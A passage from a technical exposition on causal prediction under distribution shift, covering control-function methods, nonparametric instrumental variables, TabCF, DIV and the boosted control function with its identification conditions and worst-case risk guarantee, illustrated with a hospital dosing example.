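Independence and full invariance are equivalent if the test distributions satisfy the condition of Theorem 4.1 and the allowed shifts include setting Z to any single value. We can't check full invariance from the data beyond the training values of Z, so it has to follow from assumptions about how Z acts. Gnecco and colleagues assume that Z has a linear, additive effect on X, which lets the boosted control function keep its guarantee at new values of Z. That assumption excludes the simulation above, where Z changes the spread of X1 and removes its confounding. Gnecco and colleagues leave open which notion of invariance would give provable guarantees when there is hidden confounding and Z acts non-additively.

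## Control functions when there are enough instruments

When Z has an additive effect on X, we can use it for more than testing residuals. Subtracting the dose that a hospital's policy implies from the dose a patient received gives V for every training patient, and V contains everything that the dose reveals about the hidden confounder. The control function approach therefore adds V to the regression as an extra covariate. Newey, Powell and Vella (1999), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models*, give a version for curves, which has two steps:

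1. Regress X on Z and keep the residual, V.
2. Regress Y on X and V together, as a sum f(X) + ℓ(V). The function f is the estimate of f0.

If both steps fit straight lines, the coefficient on X is exactly the two-stage least-squares estimate. Holovchak and colleagues note that with nonlinear fits, the control function approach and two-stage least squares give different estimates.

### Why adding V removes the confounding

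The derivation takes three steps, and each uses a different assumption. The error of Y is additive, so

E[Y | X = x, V = v] = f0(x) + E[U | X = x, V = v]

X equals MZ + V, so knowing X and V is the same as knowing MZ and V:

E[U | X = x, V = v] = E[U | MZ = x − v, V = v]

Z is independent of the pair (U, V), so among patients with the same V, Z carries no information about U:

E[U | MZ = x − v, V = v] = E[U | V = v]

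Writing λ(v) for the control function E[U | V = v], we get

E[Y | X = x, V = v] = f0(x) + λ(v)

In the restatement by Gnecco and colleagues, the classical model requires only that V has mean zero at every value of Z and that E[U | V, Z] = E[U | V], which is weaker than full independence.

In the hospital example, some patients at a cautious hospital and some at a liberal hospital each received two units more than the local policy implies. The two groups received different doses but are equally ill on average, so the average difference in their lactate is an effect of the dose.

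Suppose now that X = Z + V and Y = X² + V + noise, where Z and V are independent standard normal variables. Z and V contribute equally to X, so V averages x/2 among patients with X = x, and a regression on X alone converges to x² + x/2. A regression on X and V converges to x² + v, where the first term is f0. The extra x/2 in the regression on X alone also depends on the variance of Z. If that variance is 9 in a new set of hospitals, V averages only x/10 at X = x.

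### When the regression can separate f0 from the control function

The second regression determines the sum f0(x) + λ(v), but it may not determine how to split it. Suppose another pair, f and ℓ, has the same sum, and let δ = f − f0. Then for every z and v that occur,

δ(Mz + v) = λ(v) − ℓ(v)

The right side doesn't involve z. With a single covariate, differentiating with respect to z gives M·δ′(Mz + v) = 0, so if M is not zero, δ is constant and f differs from f0 only by that constant. Since U has mean zero, λ(V) must also have mean zero, which fixes the constant.

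With several covariates, the same step shows that δ has zero slope along every column of M. This makes δ constant only if the columns span the whole space, so Z must move X in every direction and needs at least as many components as X. The boosted control function is designed for the case where Z has fewer. The argument also needs differentiable functions and a continuous Z, because we vary z a little while holding v fixed.

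Gaps in the values V can take may also leave f0 partly undetermined. Suppose Z is uniform between 0 and 0.5 and V is either −1 or 1. X then lies between −1 and −0.5 or between 1 and 1.5. If we raise f0 by 1 on the upper interval and lower λ(1) by 1, no prediction changes. The data therefore determine the shape of f0 within each interval but not its height on one interval relative to the other. This problem does not arise if V can take every real value, as a normal variable can.

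With two hospitals, Z takes only two values, so we cannot differentiate with respect to z. If Z is 0 or 1 and X = Z + V, the condition on δ becomes δ(v + 1) = δ(v). The sine wave that the independence restriction failed to rule out satisfies this condition, so adding it to f0 and subtracting it from λ leaves the sum unchanged.

Restricting the control function solves this problem. If λ and ℓ are both linear, then δ(v) = a + bv for some a and b. Moving to the second hospital adds b to δ, which must stay the same, so b is zero. Two hospitals are then enough for an unrestricted f0, provided V takes every value. The control function is linear if U and V are jointly normal. Any polynomial would also work, because only constant polynomials are periodic. But we cannot tell from two hospitals' data whether λ is a polynomial, so this identification depends on an assumption about how illness affects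 both the dose and lactate.

### Compared with nonparametric instrumental variables

NILE and the neural-network methods DeepIV and DeepGMM don't use V. Like other nonparametric instrumental variable methods, they look for a function f whose average at each value of Z matches the average of Y:

E[Y | Z = z] = E[f(X) | Z = z]

Solving this equation for f means undoing an average, and averaging flattens curves. Newey (2013), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation*, calculates how much when X and Z are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If f is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of uncorrelated polynomials, averaging over X given Z multiplies the degree-d term by ρ^d. Recovering f requires dividing each term by ρ^d, which also magnifies the sampling error, so small errors in the estimated averages can cause very large errors in f. Mathematicians call such a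 problem ill-posed.

The control function approach avoids this inversion because Y, X and V are all available for each patient. However, X and V are correlated, which makes their effects harder to separate. In the normal case, the correlation between a polynomial of degree d in X and the same polynomial in V is (1 − ρ²) to the power d/2. This falls as d rises, so higher-degree terms are easier to separate. The table applies both calculations to X = Z + V, where ρ² is 1/2. It gives the ratio of each coefficient's variance to its variance in an ordinary regression with the same noise, ignoring the error in estimating V.

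| Degree of the term | Nonparametric instrumental variables | Control function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.00 |

With weak instruments the contrast is much greater. Newey's example is a well-known study of schooling and wages that uses quarter of birth as the instrument and has a ρ² of only 0.00133. This implies that the variance of the quadratic coefficient is about 750 times that of the linear coefficient, whereas in the control function calculation the ratio is about one half. In a study of household spending that Newey also discusses, ρ² is about 0.25, so the ratio is only four, and nonparametric instrumental variable methods did find curvature.

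In the earlier two-hospital example, the additional information comes from comparing patients with equal V. The misleading cubic adds (x³ − 4x)/14 to f0. This term averages zero in both hospitals, so comparing hospital averages doesn't rule out the cubic. But for patients with V = 2, the term equals 15/14 in the hospital with Z = 1 and −3/14 in the other, so comparing these patients across hospitals rules it out.

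This information is only as good as the equation for X. With hospital labels, additivity means that the distribution of doses has the same shape in every hospital and differs only in location, which one can check. Suppose it is false, with X = −1 + V in one hospital and X = 1 + 3V in the other, equal numbers of patients in each, and Y = V, so that the dose has no effect at all. The first step now produces a residual W, which equals V in the first hospital and 3V in the second. In both hospitals,

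Y = (1 − X²)/6 + (4W + W²)/6

The second regression fits the data perfectly, but its estimated dose effect is −x²/6 when the true effect is zero. The moment restriction still holds for the true f0 because U averages zero in both hospitals, but two hospitals give too few equations to determine a curve. Newey concludes that neither approach is more general than the other. If we trust the equation for X, the control function is usually the better choice for estimating curvature.

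### Errors that are not additive

In that example the second hospital triples every deviation from its average, but it does not change the patients' order. A patient at the 90th percentile of V receives a dose at the 90th percentile in either hospital. Imbens and Newey (2009), in *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity*, use this rank as the control variable:

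V = F(X | Z)

V is now the share of patients with the same Z whose dose is at most X, so it lies between 0 and 1. The model is X = g(Z, η) and Y = f(X, U), where the dose must increase strictly with a single unobserved quantity η. U can have any number of components and can interact with the dose. The model therefore allows a drug to help some patients more than others, although this violates the independence restriction that HSIC-X uses.

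Because the dose increases with η, V gives the patient's rank in η. Among patients with the same V, only Z makes the dose vary, and Z is independent of U and η together. Within such a group, the outcomes at X = x therefore show what would happen if somebody gave the whole group dose x. Averaging over the groups gives the distribution of Y when X is set to x:

P(Y ≤ y when X is set to x) = ∫ P(Y ≤ y | X = x, V = v) dv

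where the integral runs from 0 to 1.

The average includes every rank, so we need patients of every rank at every dose x. This common-support condition fails with two hospitals, which provide at most two ranks at any dose. The additive model needs much less, because its λ(v) is the same at every dose and we can learn it wherever rank v occurs.

Even a continuous instrument can leave many ranks of the hidden term η unobserved at a given dose if its range is limited. Suppose the dose is X = Z + η, with Z uniform between 0 and 3 and η normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Patients with a dose of 1.5 must have η between −1.5 and 1.5, which leaves out 29% of the ranks. At the 95th percentile of the dose, about 80% are missing. Imbens and Newey give bounds for such cases. If nothing is known about the missing ranks, the probability that Y ≤ y could lie anywhere in an interval as wide as the missing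 share.

### TabCF

*TabCF* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quantities in this formula with a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many synthetic datasets. Given a new dataset and a new case, the model predicts a distribution without further fitting. TabCF uses the model first to predict the distribution of X from Z, which gives each patient's rank, and then to predict the distribution of Y from X and the rank. It then takes a plain average of the second prediction over the ranks in the sample to estimate the distribution of Y when X is set from outside. It does not target prediction under shifts in Z.

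The main simulations cover six designs, which combine two equations for X with three for Y, and average over 100 simulated datasets. TabCF was among the most accurate methods for the mean outcome in all six. With 4,000 observations, it clearly outperformed DIV (the neural-network method of Holovchak and colleagues) and IVQR (an instrumental variable method for quantiles) at estimating quantiles.

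A further experiment weakens the instrument. In its simplest design for X,

X = 1.5 + κ(Z − 1.5) + H + e1

Y = 3 sin(2X) + 2X − 3H + e2

where Z has standard deviation 0.75 and the other variables are standard normal. In the second design, Z also changes the spread of X. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated median outcome, for TabCF with each of two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL.

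| Effect of Z on X | κ | TabCF (TabPFN) | TabCF (TabICL) | DIV | IVQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 0.05 | 5.51 | 3.86 | 7.32 | 5.33 |
| Mean only | 0.25 | 1.88 | 1.57 | 4.95 | 4.42 |
| Mean and spread | 0.05 | 2.53 | 4.08 | 7.63 | 5.28 |
| Mean and spread | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 4.50 | 4.55 |

A method that gets the straight-line trend right but misses the sine wave has an error of about 4.5. In the mean-only design, a perfect regression of Y on X that ignores confounding has an error of about 4. At κ = 0.05, where Z explains less than 0.1% of the variance of X, TabCF does no better than this regression, or only slightly better. At κ = 0.25, Z explains about 1.7% of the variance, and TabCF removes more than half of the error. DIV and IVQR seem to miss the wave entirely.

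The comparison is slightly unfair to DIV because Chen and colleagues ran it with default settings. In its developers' tests, with 10,000 observations and a stronger instrument, DIV followed the same wave closely. It also did slightly better than TabCF in some of the other weak-instrument designs.

Chen and colleagues also tested TabCF with Z uniform between 0 and 3. They describe the violation of common support as moderate because they evaluated only the middle 90% of doses, but by the calculation above, up to 80% of the ranks are missing within that range. TabCF stayed competitive. The formula cannot explain this, so it must result from the foundation model extrapolating to ranks missing from the data at those doses. This extrapolation may be less accurate for less regular functions.

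Users can check that the estimated ranks are uniform and independent of Z, and that Y is independent of Z given X and the rank. Failing either check reveals a problem, but Chen and colleagues stress that passing both doesn't prove the assumptions. Foundation models can also take in only a limited amount of data at once, so TabCF does not always improve with a larger sample.

### The distributional instrumental variable method

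Like TabCF, DIV estimates the distribution of Y when X is set, but it fits the equations for X and Y jointly and never computes a control variable. Its loss is the average distance between simulated and real pairs (X, Y) with the same Z, minus half the average distance between two simulated pairs. The second term keeps the simulated data as spread out as the real data.

Fitting the whole distribution still requires assumptions. In the most general model that Holovchak and colleagues consider, identification requires a strictly monotone equation for X and common support, much as in Imbens and Newey's result. If the equation for X is linear, common support means MZ must reach every point in the covariate space.

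Restricting the outcome to Y = f(β·X + U), where f is strictly monotone, removes the need for this condition. The instrument may then have fewer components than X, and may even be discrete, provided it does more than shift the covariates. These results concern what could be determined from unlimited data. The consistency proof for the estimator covers only linear models with one covariate, one instrument and bounded variables.

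The simulations also include the classical control function, fitted with splines, and its results match the theory. In one design, X = α(Z + H) + 0.5e1, so Z only shifts X, and the error of Y is additive. At α = 1, the control function's mean squared error was 0.003, the lowest of all the methods. At α = 0, Z has no effect on X, so V and X are the same variable and the second regression can't separate them. The error rose to 0.395, even though H doesn't affect X either, so an ordinary regression would have been correct.

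In the other design, Z multiplies the noise in X, and Y's error is not additive. The control function's error in this design was 0.243 at α = 1, compared with 0.002 for DIV.

The control function can fail badly in practice. On the data on ten genes, the spline control function's median error in the 50 test environments was 7.77, about 30 times that of DIV and 12 times that of engression, which ignores confounding. Its predictions also changed far more than those of any other method when Holovchak and colleagues left out one training environment at a time. They suspect that the instrument did not move the nine covariates in nine independent directions. This is plausible, because about 94% of the training cells came from a single environment with no intervention. They leave it to future work to design a version of DIV for prediction under such shifts.

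### Predicting the effect of an unseen policy

Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, ask about Z itself: what would the average outcome be under a policy z* outside the range of the training data? Regressing Y on Z can't answer this, because the regression function could take any values outside that range. But if X = MZ + V and Z is independent of U and V, then

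E[Y when Z is set to z*] = E[f0(Mz* + V)]

The control function approach gives f0, M and the distribution of V. For X = Z + V and f0(x) = x², the answer is z*² + 1. Extrapolation is possible because V spreads the doses far beyond the range of policies. If Z lies between −1 and 1, a patient with Z = 1 and V = 2 has a dose of 3, which is typical under a policy of 3. For this argument to hold, V must take every value. Z must also affect X linearly, because otherwise we would not know where z* would move the doses.

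In a finite sample, the tails of V limit how far this can go. If Z is uniform between −1 and 1 and V is standard normal, only about 42 of 10,000 training patients have a dose above 3, while half of all patients would under a policy of 3.

The paper also covers the case where we observe X only through an unknown nonlinear transformation, for example as the pixels of an image. It trains a neural network to recover X from the transformed data, requiring that the average of the recovered variables be linear in Z. Under regularity conditions, this determines X up to an invertible linear map and a constant, which is enough because the estimate of f0 can absorb both.

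The simplest simulation has 10,000 observations, with f0(x) = −2x + 10 sin(x), U equal to V³/5 plus noise, and Z uniform between −γ and γ. The method extrapolated almost perfectly at γ = 1.2 and less well at 0.7 and 0.2, while a neural network that predicted Y from Z failed outside the training range. In other simulations, Z had 2, 4 or 10 dimensions, with values between −1 and 1 in each dimension for training and between −3 and −1 for testing. The method's error was far below the network's and close to that of a version that used the true X. None of the simulations tested the method on data that violate the linearity assumption.

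The main target is thus the effect of setting Z, but the same paper also gives a formula for prediction under a shift in Z. For a patient with dose x in a hospital with policy z*, the best prediction is

f0(x) + λ(x − Mz*)

In the quadratic example, a patient with a dose of 5 has V = 2 if the policy is 3, and the prediction is 27. If the policy is 6, the same dose gives V = −1, and the prediction is 24. The causal function predicts 25 in both hospitals, and its risk is higher by 1, the variance of V. The formula requires knowing the new hospital's policy. If nobody recorded it, V is unknown and the prediction can use only X.

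## The boosted control function: definition, identification and guarantee

If nobody recorded a new hospital's policy, we can't calculate V for its patients, but we may still know part of V. Suppose a more liberal policy raises the doses of two drugs by the same amount. The difference between a patient's two doses then doesn't depend on the policy, so it is related to the patient's illness in the same way in every hospital. Gnecco and colleagues define the boosted control function (BCF) by adding this kind of information to the causal function.

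Gnecco and colleagues use the additive model X = MZ + V and Y = f0(X) + U, with Z independent of the pair (U, V). The causal function f0 may be nonlinear. The matrix M may have any rank, so Z can have far fewer components than X. Only the distribution of Z changes between training and test, and Z may take test values that never occurred in training. They also describe the model in terms of a hidden confounder H, but the two descriptions are equivalent only for interventions on Z. The guarantee below therefore doesn't cover interventions on X.

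### Directions that Z does not move

If X has p components and M has rank q, then Z moves X in q independent directions. Another p − q directions are orthogonal to every column of M. Take p − q unit vectors in these directions, orthogonal to each other, and make them the columns of a matrix R. Then RᵀM = 0, so

RᵀX = RᵀMZ + RᵀV = RᵀV

We can therefore calculate RᵀV for any patient from X alone, without knowing the hospital's policy. To find R, we only need to regress X on Z, which identifies M as long as no component of Z is an exact linear combination of the others.

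In many applications, most covariate directions do not shift. For example, the average covariates of nine hospitals can differ in at most eight independent directions. With 50 covariates, the hospitals therefore have the same averages in at least 42 independent directions.

The definition of the BCF uses the control function λ(v) = E[U | V = v]:

BCF(x) = f0(x) + E[λ(V) | RᵀX = Rᵀx]

We can write the second term as φ(Rᵀx), the average outcome error among patients with the same value of RᵀX. HSIC-X-pen had a similar term, φ(XR), in its worst-case guarantee, but XR consisted of whole covariates that Z does not affect. For the BCF, it is enough for some combination of the covariates to be unaffected by Z.

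If M has rank p, there are no unmoved directions, φ is zero, and the BCF is the causal function. If Z doesn't move X at all, every direction is unmoved and the BCF is the conditional mean of Y given X, which least squares estimates. In the earlier example with X1 = Z + V1 and X2 = V2, the BCF is X1 + 2·X2, the best invariant predictor.

Substituting the model into the residual gives

Y − BCF(X) = U − φ(RᵀV)

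Z does not appear on the right, so the residual has the same distribution however Z changes. This is the strong form of invariance that Gnecco and colleagues require, and it holds even at values of Z that are not in the training data. It also holds for any shift of X along the columns of M, which matters when Z is a hospital label. A new hospital has a label that never occurred in training, but the BCF's risk stays the same there if the distribution of U and V is unchanged and the hospital's average covariates differ from the others' only in directions in which the training hospitals differ.

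The BCF never has a higher risk than the causal function under a shift in Z. The residual of f0 is U, which is the sum of U − φ(RᵀV) and φ(RᵀV). These two parts are uncorrelated, so

risk of f0 = risk of the BCF + E[φ(RᵀV)²]

and neither term on the right depends on Z.

### Two explanations with the same BCF

The following example, adapted from the paper, shows why the BCF can be a better target than f0. Let

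X1 = Z + V1

X2 = Z + V2

Y = X1 + U

where Z, V1 and V2 are independent standard normal variables and U is V1 plus noise small enough to leave out of the arithmetic. X1 and X2 could be the doses of two drugs, with Z describing how liberally the hospital prescribes both. Only the first drug affects lactate, and sicker patients get more of it.

The second regression of the control function approach, of Y on X and V, finds

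E[Y | X, V] = X1 + V1

One way to split this sum is the true one, with f0(x) = x1 and λ(v) = v1. But X1 − V1 and X2 − V2 both equal Z, so

X1 + V1 = X2 + 2V1 − V2

and the split f(x) = x2 with ℓ(v) = 2v1 − v2 fits exactly as well. In the first model only the first drug matters, and in the second model only the second drug does. The two models also imply the same joint distribution of X and Y for every distribution of Z, so we couldn't tell them apart even with data from a thousand hospitals with different policies. They disagree about what happens if somebody raises the first dose and leaves everything else alone. Lactate rises in the first model and stays the same in the second.

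Now compute the BCF from each model. The only column of M is (1, 1), so the unmoved direction is the difference X1 − X2, which equals V1 − V2. Among patients for whom this difference is t, V1 averages t/2 and V2 averages −t/2. The first model therefore gives

x1 + (x1 − x2)/2

In the second model, 2V1 − V2 averages 3t/2, which gives

x2 + 3(x1 − x2)/2

Both are 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. The BCF is the same even though the two models disagree about which drug works.

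A high dose of the second drug suggests that the hospital prescribes liberally, which makes a high dose of the first drug a weaker sign of illness. The BCF adjusts for this by subtracting 0.5 for each unit of the second drug, so the coefficient of −0.5 is not an effect of that drug. These coefficients are therefore unsuitable for deciding on a treatment.

Least squares also uses the second drug as a clue to the policy, but it relies on how much Z varied in training. It converges to (5/3)·X1 − (1/3)·X2. The residuals are

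- least squares: (V1 + V2 − Z)/3
- BCF: (V1 + V2)/2
- causal function: V1

If Z has variance k² at test time, the least-squares risk is 2/9 + k²/9, while the other two risks stay at 1/2 and 1. The last column of the table gives the lowest possible risk for each distribution, k²/(2k² + 1). Reaching it requires knowing k².

| Variance of Z at test time | Least squares | BCF | Causal function | Lowest possible risk |
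|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (training) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 11.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.498 |

The BCF has lower risk than least squares when the variance k² exceeds 2.5, but the causal function does so only when k² exceeds 7. For variances between 2.5 and 7, the BCF has the lowest risk of the three and the causal function has the highest.

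None of these numbers depends on f0 being a straight line. Replace it with x1², or any other function, and each of the three predictors is still f0 plus a correction for the confounding. When we subtract the prediction from Y, f0 cancels and leaves the same residuals. (Least squares here means the best function of any shape, not the best straight line.)

The control function can also be nonlinear, and then the risks change. If U = V1² − 1, the BCF is f0(x) + (x1 − x2)²/4 − 1/2. Its risk is 1.5, compared with 2 for the causal function and about 1.11 for least squares in training. The unmoved direction is less useful than before, since it removes only a quarter of the causal function's risk. Least squares now deteriorates faster because its error grows with the square of Z, and its risk is about 5.9 at k² = 9.

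### When the training data identify the BCF

We compared two splits in the example, but the BCF is identified in general only if every split that fits the training data gives the same BCF. Gnecco and colleagues give two sets of conditions that guarantee this, one for a continuous Z and one for a categorical Z.

**Continuous Z.** Suppose f0 and the control function are differentiable, and let f and ℓ be another pair with the same sum. As in the classical case, δ = f − f0 has zero slope along every column of M. With fewer instruments than covariates, δ can still vary along the unmoved directions, so for some function h

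δ(x) = h(Rᵀx)

(As before, gaps in the support can break this step.) Since the two sums are equal, ℓ(v) = λ(v) − h(Rᵀv). The alternative split has moved h from the control function into f. Taking the average of ℓ(V) given RᵀX gives φ(Rᵀx) − h(Rᵀx), because h depends only on RᵀX. The BCF of the alternative split is therefore

f0(x) + h(Rᵀx) + φ(Rᵀx) − h(Rᵀx) = f0(x) + φ(Rᵀx)

The function h, which was −(x1 − x2) in the example, cancels. A constant that the second regression assigns to the wrong part cancels in the same way, so misplacing the intercept does no harm.

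When Z is categorical, as with a few hospitals, we can't differentiate with respect to z. In this case, Gnecco and colleagues assume that the control function is linear and that the environments overlap, meaning that the same values of X occur in different hospitals.

Take the two-drug example with two hospitals, Z = 1 and Z = −1, and a patient in each with doses (1, 0). The patient in the first hospital has V = (0, −1), and the one in the second has V = (2, 1). If both control functions are linear, their difference is a + b1v1 + b2v2 for some constants. Because the two splits have the same sum, this difference has to equal δ(1, 0) for both patients, so

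a − b2 = a + 2b1 + b2

which means that b1 + b2 = 0. The two control functions can therefore differ only by a constant and a multiple of v1 − v2, which is the unmoved direction, and the cancellation works as before. With more hospitals, not every pair has to overlap. If the first overlaps with the second and the second with the third, the comparison carries over to all three.

The earlier sawtooth example shows why overlap is necessary. The dose ranges of its two training hospitals meet only at 0, and the sawtooth equals V for every training patient. A regression on X and V therefore can't distinguish the true model, in which the dose has no effect and the control function is v, from one in which the sawtooth is the causal function and there is no confounding. Both control functions are linear. The BCF defined from the true model is still zero and invariant, but the data don't identify it.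 If V ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 instead of from −1 to 1, the hospitals would share the doses between −0.5 and 0.5, and data at these doses would rule out the second model.

Linearity is a strong assumption, because we have little reason to expect illness to affect doses and lactate in such a regular way. The assumption is unnecessary if a continuous measure of prescribing policy is available.

### The price of invariance

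On the training distribution, the BCF can't have a lower risk than the conditional mean of Y given X. Proposition 13 of Gnecco and colleagues gives the exact difference. U has the average λ(V) given X and V, so

E[Y | X] = f0(X) + E[λ(V) | X]

The BCF replaces the last term with φ(RᵀX), the average of λ(V) given only the unmoved directions. The residual of the conditional mean is uncorrelated with every function of X, including the difference between the two predictors. The cross term therefore disappears when we square and average, which leaves

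risk of the BCF − risk of E[Y | X] = E[(E[λ(V) | X] − φ(RᵀX))²]

This is the loss from requiring invariance. It measures how much more information X contains about the confounding than RᵀX does. The loss is zero if the moved directions contain no further information about it, and in particular if there is no confounding.

In the two-drug example, the two corrections are

E[V1 | X] = (2·X1 − X2)/3

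φ(RᵀX) = (X1 − X2)/2

and their difference is (X1 + X2)/6. Since X1 + X2 has variance 6, the average square of the difference is 6/36 = 1/6, exactly the gap between 1/2 and 1/3.

The same formula applies to any other distribution of Z, if E[Y | X] refers to that distribution. With variance k², the price is

1/(2(2k² + 1))

This is 1/2 when Z is constant and about 0.002 when k² is 100. When every hospital has the same known policy, the first dose reveals V1 exactly, and ignoring that information makes predictions much worse. When policies vary widely, the level of the doses mostly reflects the policy, and only the difference between the doses is still informative about illness.

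The BCF's risk also depends on which exogenous variables one includes. Suppose the hospitals in the example had a second policy that affected only the first drug. Z would then move X in both directions, the BCF would equal the causal function, and its risk would rise from 1/2 to 1. The second policy would make f0 identifiable, but the predictor would have to withstand more kinds of shift. If the second policy will never change, we could treat its variation as part of V and keep a predictor with lower risk, but that choice has to be based on knowledge of the hospitals.

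### The worst-case guarantee

Theorem 15 of Gnecco and colleagues states that the BCF solves the distribution generalization problem. Besides identification on the training data, it relies on two assumptions:

- The functions belong to a class in which the values on the training support determine a function everywhere.
- The shifts are strong enough that, in the limit, only the unmoved directions are informative about the confounding. In other words, the allowed distributions of Z include some for which the price of invariance is as close to zero as we like.

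The first assumption lets us find the BCF, and the second makes it optimal. The argument for optimality is short. Let r be the risk of the BCF, which is the same for every allowed distribution. By the formula for the price, no function can have a risk below

r − price

under a given distribution. Its worst-case risk is at least as high as its risk under any one distribution, and there are distributions with a price close to zero. So no function has a worst-case risk below r. It also follows that no invariant function has a lower training risk than the BCF, because an invariant function would keep that lower risk under every shift. The BCF is therefore the invariant most predictive function.

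Christiansen and colleagues required a single predictor that is near-optimal in every model that fits the training data. The two-drug example shows how the BCF can meet this requirement when f0 is unknown. Both models fit the data and their causal functions differ, but they have the same BCF, which is optimal in both. The sufficient conditions that Christiansen and colleagues gave for nonlinear functions exclude this example because they require the data to identify f0 on the support.

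The argument also gives a bound for weaker shifts. Under each allowed distribution, the BCF's risk exceeds that of the best predictor for that distribution by some amount. If the smallest such excess is not zero, the BCF's worst-case risk is above the optimum by at most that excess. In the example, the difference is at most 1/6 if the training distribution is one of the allowed distributions. If the variance of Z can be at most 4, the optimal predictor is the best one for a variance of exactly 4. Its worst-case risk is 4/9, or about 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the BCF. If f0 is linear, anchor regression with a penalty parameter of 4 gives this predictor, by a theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues that equates the penalized training error with the worst-case risk over shifts of limited size. But the improvement over the BCF is small, and one has to know the limit on the variance in advance.

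### How strong the shifts have to be

Gnecco and colleagues show that the second assumption holds if Z can be normal with arbitrarily large variance in every direction, and either the errors U and V are jointly normal or the control function is bounded. As the variance of Z grows, we can learn less about V from X in a moved direction, because almost any value of V could have produced that X together with a suitable Z. In the limit, we can learn only RᵀV. With normal errors, we can calculate the average squared difference directly and show that it goes to zero, as in the example. With other errors, a control function that takes huge values for rare patients could in principle keep this difference from vanishing, and boundedness rules this out.

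These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, the control function v1² − 1 from above is unbounded and U is not normal, but the lowest possible risk still rises to the BCF's risk of 1.5 as k² grows.

The shifts also don't have to be normal. Suppose each test hospital has one fixed policy z, which can be any number. Someone who knew z could compute V1 = X1 − z and predict without error in that hospital, so the BCF's risk is always 1/2 higher than the best possible risk there. The BCF still has the smallest worst-case risk over z. Any predictor's largest risk over all z is at least its average risk over a normal mixture of z values, and the lowest achievable average risk approaches 1/2 as the mixture widens.

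A requirement of this kind seems hard to avoid. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* proves that predictors using a stable subset of the covariates are worst-case optimal, also under conditions on the interventions. It gives examples showing that these conditions cannot in general be dropped.

The theorem's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together in practice. Very strong shifts make the BCF optimal, but they also move X far from the training data, where the BCF's predictions depend entirely on how we extrapolate. With a finite sample, this is a problem even if X has full support. In the two-drug example, about 95% of training doses lie between −2.8 and 2.8, but at k² = 100 nearly 80% of test doses fall outside that range. The risk stays constant only if f0 continues as assumed beyond that range.

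The structure of the BCF limits how much we have to extrapolate. The input of φ is RᵀX, whose distribution is the same in training and testing, so φ never has to extrapolate. Only f0, or whichever equivalent function the second regression finds, has to extrapolate, and only along the directions that Z moves. With one policy score and 50 covariates, there is only one such direction. But f0 may behave differently along that direction for different values of the other covariates, so extrapolating it is harder than extending a single curve.

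### When Z affects the outcome directly

So far Z has affected Y only through X. This is a demanding assumption for hospitals, since a hospital that prescribes liberally may also have better nurses. The BCF can tolerate some direct effects. Suppose that

Y = f0(X) + c·Z + U

where c is a vector of coefficients. Gnecco and colleagues allow this if c = Mᵀa for some vector a. They call this the projectability condition, a term they take from the work on anchor regression. It means that any change in Z that leaves MZ the same also leaves the direct effect the same. Under this condition,

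c·Z = a·MZ = a·(X − V)

so we can rewrite the equation for Y as

Y = [f0(X) + a·X] + [U − a·V]

The first bracket is a function of X. The second contains only U and V and is independent of Z. The model therefore has its original form, with a new function and a new error, so everything above applies to it. We may not be able to recover Z from X − V if M has dependent columns, but we only need c·Z.

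Add a direct effect of 2Z to the two-drug example, so that Y = X1 + 2Z + V1. Since Z = X1 − V1, this is 3·X1 − V1, and the BCF is

3·x1 − (x1 − x2)/2 = 2.5·x1 + 0.5·x2

Its residual is −(V1 + V2)/2 and its risk is still 1/2. The causal function's residual is V1 + 2Z, so its risk is 1 + 4k², which is 5 in training and grows without limit as k increases. Because Z has a direct effect, the causal function is no longer invariant, and even a method that recovered f0 perfectly would predict poorly.

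The condition holds when the columns of M are linearly independent, because a suitable a then exists for every c. A single policy score meets the condition if it affects at least one covariate. Independent columns are plausible in problems with many covariates and few instruments, which the BCF is meant for. We can also check the condition, because the training data identify M. The direct effect must be linear. If it were Z² in the example, it would equal (X1 − V1)², which includes the product of X1 and V1 and can't be separated into a function of X and a function of V.

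By the same reasoning, Z can affect the hidden confounder, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow in linear models. If liberal hospitals also admit sicker patients, we can write illness as a multiple of Z plus a part that is independent of Z. As long as illness has a linear, additive effect on both the doses and the lactate level, the multiple of Z only changes M and c. Hospitals can therefore differ in average illness, provided that illness and doses at a new hospital follow the same relation. A children's hospital is unlikely to meet this condition, because illness itself may work differently there.

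No function of X can help if the projectability condition fails. Suppose a second component of Z describes how each hospital calibrates its lactate meter. The calibration adds a constant to every value of Y measured at that hospital but has no effect on any dose. The covariates then contain no information about the calibration, so the error it causes, however large, appears in full in the residual of every predictor.

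## Estimating the boosted control function: ControlTwicing and its tests

To calculate the BCF, we need the matrix M, one valid split of Y into f(X) and a control function, and an average over the unmoved directions. In practice we have to estimate all three from a finite sample, and an error in M carries over to the other two. Gnecco and colleagues propose an algorithm called ControlTwicing for this. ("Twicing" is the statistician John Tukey's word for smoothing the residuals of a first fit and adding the result back.) It works with any flexible regression method, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The steps are:

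1. Regress X on Z with a penalty on the rank of the coefficient matrix. The result is the estimate of M.
2. Subtract the fitted values from X to get V for each training observation. Compute R, the directions orthogonal to every column of the estimated M.
3. Fit Y as f(X) + ℓ(V) by alternating between the two functions. With f fixed, regress Y − f(X) on V to update ℓ. With ℓ fixed, regress Y − ℓ(V) on X to update f.
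4. Regress the part of Y that f does not explain on RᵀX, and add the result to f.

### How the alternating fits separate the two functions

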